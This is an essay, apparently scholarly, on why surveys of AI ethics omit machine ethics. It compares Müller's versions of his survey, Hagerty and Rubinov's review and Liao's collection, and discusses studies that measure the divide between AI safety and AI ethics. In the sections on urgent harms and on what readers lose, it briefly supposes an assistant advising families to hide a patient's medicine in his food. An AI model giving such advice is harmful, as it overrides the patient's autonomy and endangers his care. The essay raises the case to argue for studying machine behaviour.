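Müller has treated machine ethics differently in three versions of one survey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as archived in 2023, has a full section on it. There he sets out Asimov's three laws and notes that roboticists had begun to use the field's basic idea, usually without assuming that their machines were moral agents in any substantial sense. He also doubts that the field has a consistent subject. On weaker definitions, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting or even acting, which we would not normally accept. Stronger definitions require an artificial moral agent, and he suspects that no machine currently meets them.

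Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Routledge handbook, is based on the same entry. He repeats the doubt almost word for word, but here he gives it as his reason for not discussing machine ethics separately. The next section of the chapter still covers artificial moral agents, including their responsibility, rights and legal status, so he mainly leaves out the question of how to make machines act morally. Müller posted the chapter online in 2025 but wrote it in April 2020, so he was not judging recent language models.

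Müller's 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry no longer includes the empty set. It separates a thin sense of "machine ethics", in which a machine only needs to have an ethical impact, from a demanding sense that concerns moral agents. Müller considers the thin sense identical to the "ethics of design", and for the demanding sense he refers readers to his discussion of agents and patients. He now gives less room to policy, because he thinks debates about it have largely separated from philosophy, and to technical safety, partly because he does not consider working out how to avoid a risk to be ethics in itself.

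### Reviews that leave a subject out without saying so

*Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) does not discuss whether machines could be moral agents and does not explain why. Hagerty and Rubinov led a team of social scientists who reviewed more than 800 journal articles and books in over a dozen languages. The team covered Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East, and Southern and Eastern Europe, concentrating on 14 countries. Over nine weeks, the researchers wrote regional and country reports of 30 to 60 pages, which a core group then combined.

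Hagerty and Rubinov found little systematic research on AI's social effects anywhere, so they also used studies of similar technologies, such as social media, mobile phones and CCTV. Their conclusions about AI are therefore partly predictions. They expect its effects to differ greatly between societies, and they think low- and middle-income countries may suffer more of the harm and receive less of the benefit. One of their cases, India's biometric identity system Aadhaar, had registered 92% of a population of 1.339 billion by 2018, so an error rate of 2% would affect nearly 25 million people. They report that problems with food rations linked to the system led to several deaths by starvation.

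Hagerty and Rubinov's view of ethics may explain why they ignore moral agency. They hold that ethics and culture are inseparable, so researchers have to study ethics in everyday life as well as in abstract philosophy. In Brazil, for example, Facebook translated "like" with a word closer to "enjoy". Users were reluctant to "enjoy" videos of violence against indigenous activists, so Facebook's algorithm treated the videos as unpopular and made them less visible. A researcher with this approach will study what people believe about machines. Hagerty and Rubinov mention scholars who connect Japan's acceptance of robots with Shinto, which recognises spirits in all beings, including robots. They add that most Japanese families prefer human carers, but they don't ask whether a robot could be a moral agent.

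They say that some systems of values are better than others, which implies that their approach lets us ask whether a moral belief is right as well as who holds it.

Microsoft funded the research, and a company that sells AI has an interest in how a review presents AI's harms. But Hagerty and Rubinov openly criticize AI's effects on inequality, and the funding doesn't obviously explain why they don't discuss moral agency.

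Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 collection of 17 essays, has whole sections on building ethics into machines and on their consciousness and moral status. But Symons points out in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even the section on the near future has no papers on privacy, bias, opacity, trust, fairness or explainability, although it does have essays on unemployment, autonomous weapons and sex robots. He considers the omission the book's most serious weakness.

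Liao's introduction covers far more topics than the essays do, so he was probably aware of the missing ones. He wrote only that he had used "broad strokes" to highlight some central themes. Symons attributes the omissions partly to timing, because much of the book came from a 2016 conference, and since then researchers have seen how social media and mobile phones changed social and political life.

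| Review | Machine ethics | Social effects | Reason given for what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller's handbook chapter | One paragraph, plus a section on moral agents | Several sections, but not employment | The concept is unclear; the handbook covers employment elsewhere |
| Stanford entry, archived in 2023 | Full section, plus one on moral agents | Several sections, including employment | No comparable omission |
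| Stanford entry, 2026 | Short section under moral status and responsibility | Most of the entry | Policy and technical safety are less central to philosophical ethics |
| Hagerty and Rubinov | None | Main subject | None |
| Liao's collection | Whole section, plus one on consciousness and moral status | A few essays | Only that the book highlights some themes |

### Limited space and an unclear concept

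Lack of space is the easiest reason to accept for leaving a topic out of a review. Müller leaves employment out of his chapter because another author covers it in the same handbook, so the omission doesn't suggest that he thinks jobs are unimportant. But lack of space can't explain why a reviewer cuts one topic and keeps another. Müller still spends about two pages of the chapter on the singularity, a hypothetical point after which AI would improve itself beyond human control.

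The singularity is also a problem for the argument from the empty set, because no superintelligent machine exists either. Müller discusses the singularity anyway because the danger would be so great that even a low probability deserves attention. This is a sensible defence, but it means that a lack of real examples is not enough to exclude a topic. If artificial moral agents deserve less attention than superintelligence, it must be because the stakes are lower.

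A concept can also be clear even if nothing fits it. Everyone understands "a person over 130 years old", although it currently describes nobody. Müller's stronger objection is that people use "machine ethics" for very different things, but a reviewer can deal with that by defining the term, as he did in 2026.

Some machines also fall between his weak and strong senses. MedEthEx, the Andersons' advice program for health workers, compares duties, which a lift door does not do. We can study how well it does this without believing that it is responsible for its advice. "Ethics of design" is a clearer label than "machine ethics", but it covers both the lift door and MedEthEx, so it does not reflect Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents.

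The strong set may well still be empty. In the 2026 entry, Müller cites researchers who conclude that language models lack essential features of moral agency, because there is no individual agent, the model does not generate its own norms, and its interactions do not shape it. Readers of the survey would not have seen this evidence if he had left out moral agency on the grounds that no machine qualifies.

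### Human responsibility and more urgent harms

A reviewer might leave out machine ethics because people are responsible for what machines do. Müller notes that we already divide responsibility for a car among its maker, its driver, the mechanic and the road authorities, and he doesn't think dividing it this way is a problem specific to AI.

If only people can be to blame for what a care robot does, reviews can reasonably spend little space on whether the robot deserves blame. They still have reason to discuss how the robot should behave, and human responsibility makes that part of machine ethics more important. People would be to blame if the robot waited too long to report a refused tablet, so those who choose the waiting time need to know how to choose it well.

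A reviewer who assumes that machines cannot be responsible is also relying on a conclusion from the debate about moral agency. The conclusion is probably right for present machines, but readers can't assess it unless the reviewer gives the argument or cites it.

Other authors object that machine ethics distracts from more urgent problems. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, for example, see the debate about robot rights as a distraction from harms to people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a similar "distraction argument" against research on whether AI could destroy humanity. According to this argument, such research takes money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised groups.

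Hagerty and Rubinov link deaths to Aadhaar, an identity system whose failures can leave people without food. Compared with such harm, the rights of robots seem a minor matter. Where people live may also affect what they consider urgent. Müller suggests that superintelligence may seem more central to people in rich and peaceful societies, while discrimination and economic injustice are more prominent in others.

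But rights belong to moral patients, so an objection to debating robot rights is not in itself an objection to studying how machines should act. Some of that study is urgent, because an assistant could already give harmful advice to a daughter who asks about hiding her father's tablets in his porridge. Even for the less urgent parts of machine ethics, the argument assumes that attention to one subject reduces attention to another. This is plausible for research grants but less so for a review, where a paragraph on machine ethics would take little space from other topics. A reviewer can justifiably give a less urgent topic less space and still tell readers that it exists.

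### The charge that machine ethics is technocratic

A technocratic approach treats a moral or political question as a technical problem for experts to solve. Suppose the residents of a care home often refuse their tablets because no nurse has time to explain what they are for. A machine ethicist asks how long the robot should wait before reporting a refusal, and answers with a number of minutes. A critic could say that this turns a dispute about staffing and money into a programming problem. The critic could add that the wrong people solve it, because an ethicist scores the duties and an engineer writes the program, while the residents, whose autonomy is one of the things scored, have no say.

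Some of this is fair. The Andersons took their principles from experts' judgements. Symons observes that language model designers try to make outputs fit the norms of polite society in communities like their own. He also complains that many contributors to Liao's collection either deny that moral philosophy is directly useful in developing AI or avoid the question. In one essay, the authors write that they "do not seek to make normative judgments about what should be done".

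Copying what people already prefer would not avoid the question. Symons quotes Shannon Vallor and Wendell Wallach, who object in the same collection that people's preferences do not show what is right. Talat and colleagues made a similar objection to Delphi.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared papers on AI ethics with papers on AI safety, a field that includes much of the work on value alignment. Participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it, were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. The charge therefore has some force against the newer research on giving machines values, as well as against the Andersons.

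Machine ethicists' best reply is that somebody will make these decisions anyway. If nobody treats the robot's waiting time as a moral question, an engineer will still set it, perhaps by copying the value from another product, which would be more technocratic than discussing it. If a written rule said that the robot waits an hour, residents would be able to learn about it and object. Symons similarly thinks that choosing and preparing training data for language models involves moral and political decisions whether or not anyone admits it, so he wants the norms behind those decisions to be open to debate.

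This reply shows that machine ethics does not have to be technocratic. A care home could let residents and their families decide how much their autonomy should count, and a machine ethicist could help program that decision and test the result. But the reply doesn't excuse projects that consult only experts. It also doesn't answer the complaint about staffing, because residents asked to choose a waiting time may reasonably say they would prefer another nurse. Machine ethicists can agree, since deciding how a robot should behave does not commit anyone to buying it.

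Research on social effects can be technocratic too. A team that picks one definition of fairness, tests a court's risk tool against it and declares the tool fair has turned a political dispute into a measurement. Symons describes recent work on privacy, fairness and bias as increasingly technical. He approves of much of it and criticises Liao's collection for neglecting methods such as differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to data to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's record is included. A reviewer who excluded machine ethics for being technocratic would have to exclude much of the research on bias and privacy for the same reason.

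### What readers lose

A reviewer who leaves out machine ethics can report that families followed an assistant's advice to hide medicine in food, but cannot explain how the assistant came to give it. Readers might learn about warnings, audits and rules for users, but not that the developer could have trained the assistant to ask whether the patient understood what he was refusing, or how to test whether it would still ask when a relative worded the question differently.

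Researchers may also waste time rediscovering old problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this can happen when two fields divide up the work without studying how the parts interact. The team that built Delphi in 2021 had to decide whose moral verdicts to collect, as the Andersons had done on a smaller scale for MedEthEx 15 years earlier. A review covering both systems would make this shared problem easy to see.

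Leaving out the social effects also has a drawback, since a reader of Liao's collection could learn a lot about how a machine might acquire moral sensitivity but very little about the machines already used to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview.

### The measured split between AI safety and AI ethics

Two groups of researchers have measured a related division between AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, including future systems that might cause a catastrophe. In these studies, "AI ethics" mostly means research on present harms, such as bias and loss of privacy.

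Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the proportion of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match would score 0.75. They called papers that scored 1 or 0 "pure" and the other 9.5% "mixed". They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

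Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. These percentages are consistent if, for every 100 collaborations between the communities, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, since 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. If two equally active groups had chosen their co-authors at random, the overall share would have been about 50%.

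Roytburg and Miller's own definitions make it unlikely that the 83.1% are, as they say, collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because it would have counted towards both their scores. Collaborations between the communities must therefore involve mixed authors. These make up 51% of the authors with at least two papers, and the percentages are consistent only if the calculation assigned them to one side or the other. The result is good evidence that people usually write with others who lean towards the same subject, but weaker evidence that the two communities are closed.

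In the study, the best-connected 5% of authors also lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains joining a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration would exist wherever the line between the communities fell. In the version published in July 2026, they still present it as a sign that work across the divide is fragile.

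The share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of up to five steps is a better sign of separation. For pairs with one researcher from each community, the share is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the community labels are random. Oddly, it is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field or with the tensions between the two fields, and one for how far it combines their concerns. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

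| Engagement | Integration | Name | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Low | High | Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 |

The researchers define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. A paper on making an image classifier work with noisy pictures would count as disengaged just because it didn't mention fairness. The scoring was also difficult. The model and the human researchers at first reached agreement of only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the later figures are not an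 independent check.

The few papers that engage with the other field, whether to bridge the two or to confront it, deal more often with normative and moral reasoning. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers do so, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Reward modelling, which tries to capture what people want in a form that can train a machine, is a subject of 25% of the bridging papers, 38% of the confrontational ones and 10% of the disengaged ones. Making systems robust against attacks is a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers but none of the bridging or confrontational ones.

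Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the two fields overlap most directly on value alignment. Some authors apply safety techniques to ethical questions, such as whose values a model should follow. Others doubt that conflicting values can be combined into a single target. Machine ethicists have worked on the same questions for two decades, so a review that excludes their work omits part of the subject on which the two fields have the most to discuss.

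### Why this is a different division

Neither study measures how far machine ethics is separate from research on social effects. Roytburg and Miller list "machine ethics" as an ethics keyword but include value alignment in their definition of safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly list moral reasoning as an ethics topic and reward modelling as a safety topic. Machine ethics therefore falls under both safety and ethics. A paper on how a care robot could learn from nurses when to report a refusal would probably count as safety, while one on whether the robot's principle is justified would probably count as ethics.

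Many people also doubt that the line divides two real camps. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the opposition between AI ethics and AI safety a false binary. They describe two overlapping communities whose members hold many different views, and worry about an "us-vs-them" conflict among people who work on how to develop and govern AI. Roytburg and Miller's data give them some support, since about half of the regular authors had matched keywords from both lists.

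A single scale from ethics to safety also hides disagreements among researchers at the same end. It would group someone who defends robot rights with someone who thinks the debate about them is a distraction, because both would count as ethics researchers.

The same objection applies to dividing researchers into those who study machine ethics and those who study social effects. Experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice belong to both subjects. So does the Moral Machine survey, which its authors used to compare cultures and other researchers used as a benchmark for machines. A reviewer can avoid the problem by sorting questions instead of researchers, which lets one paper appear under both headings.
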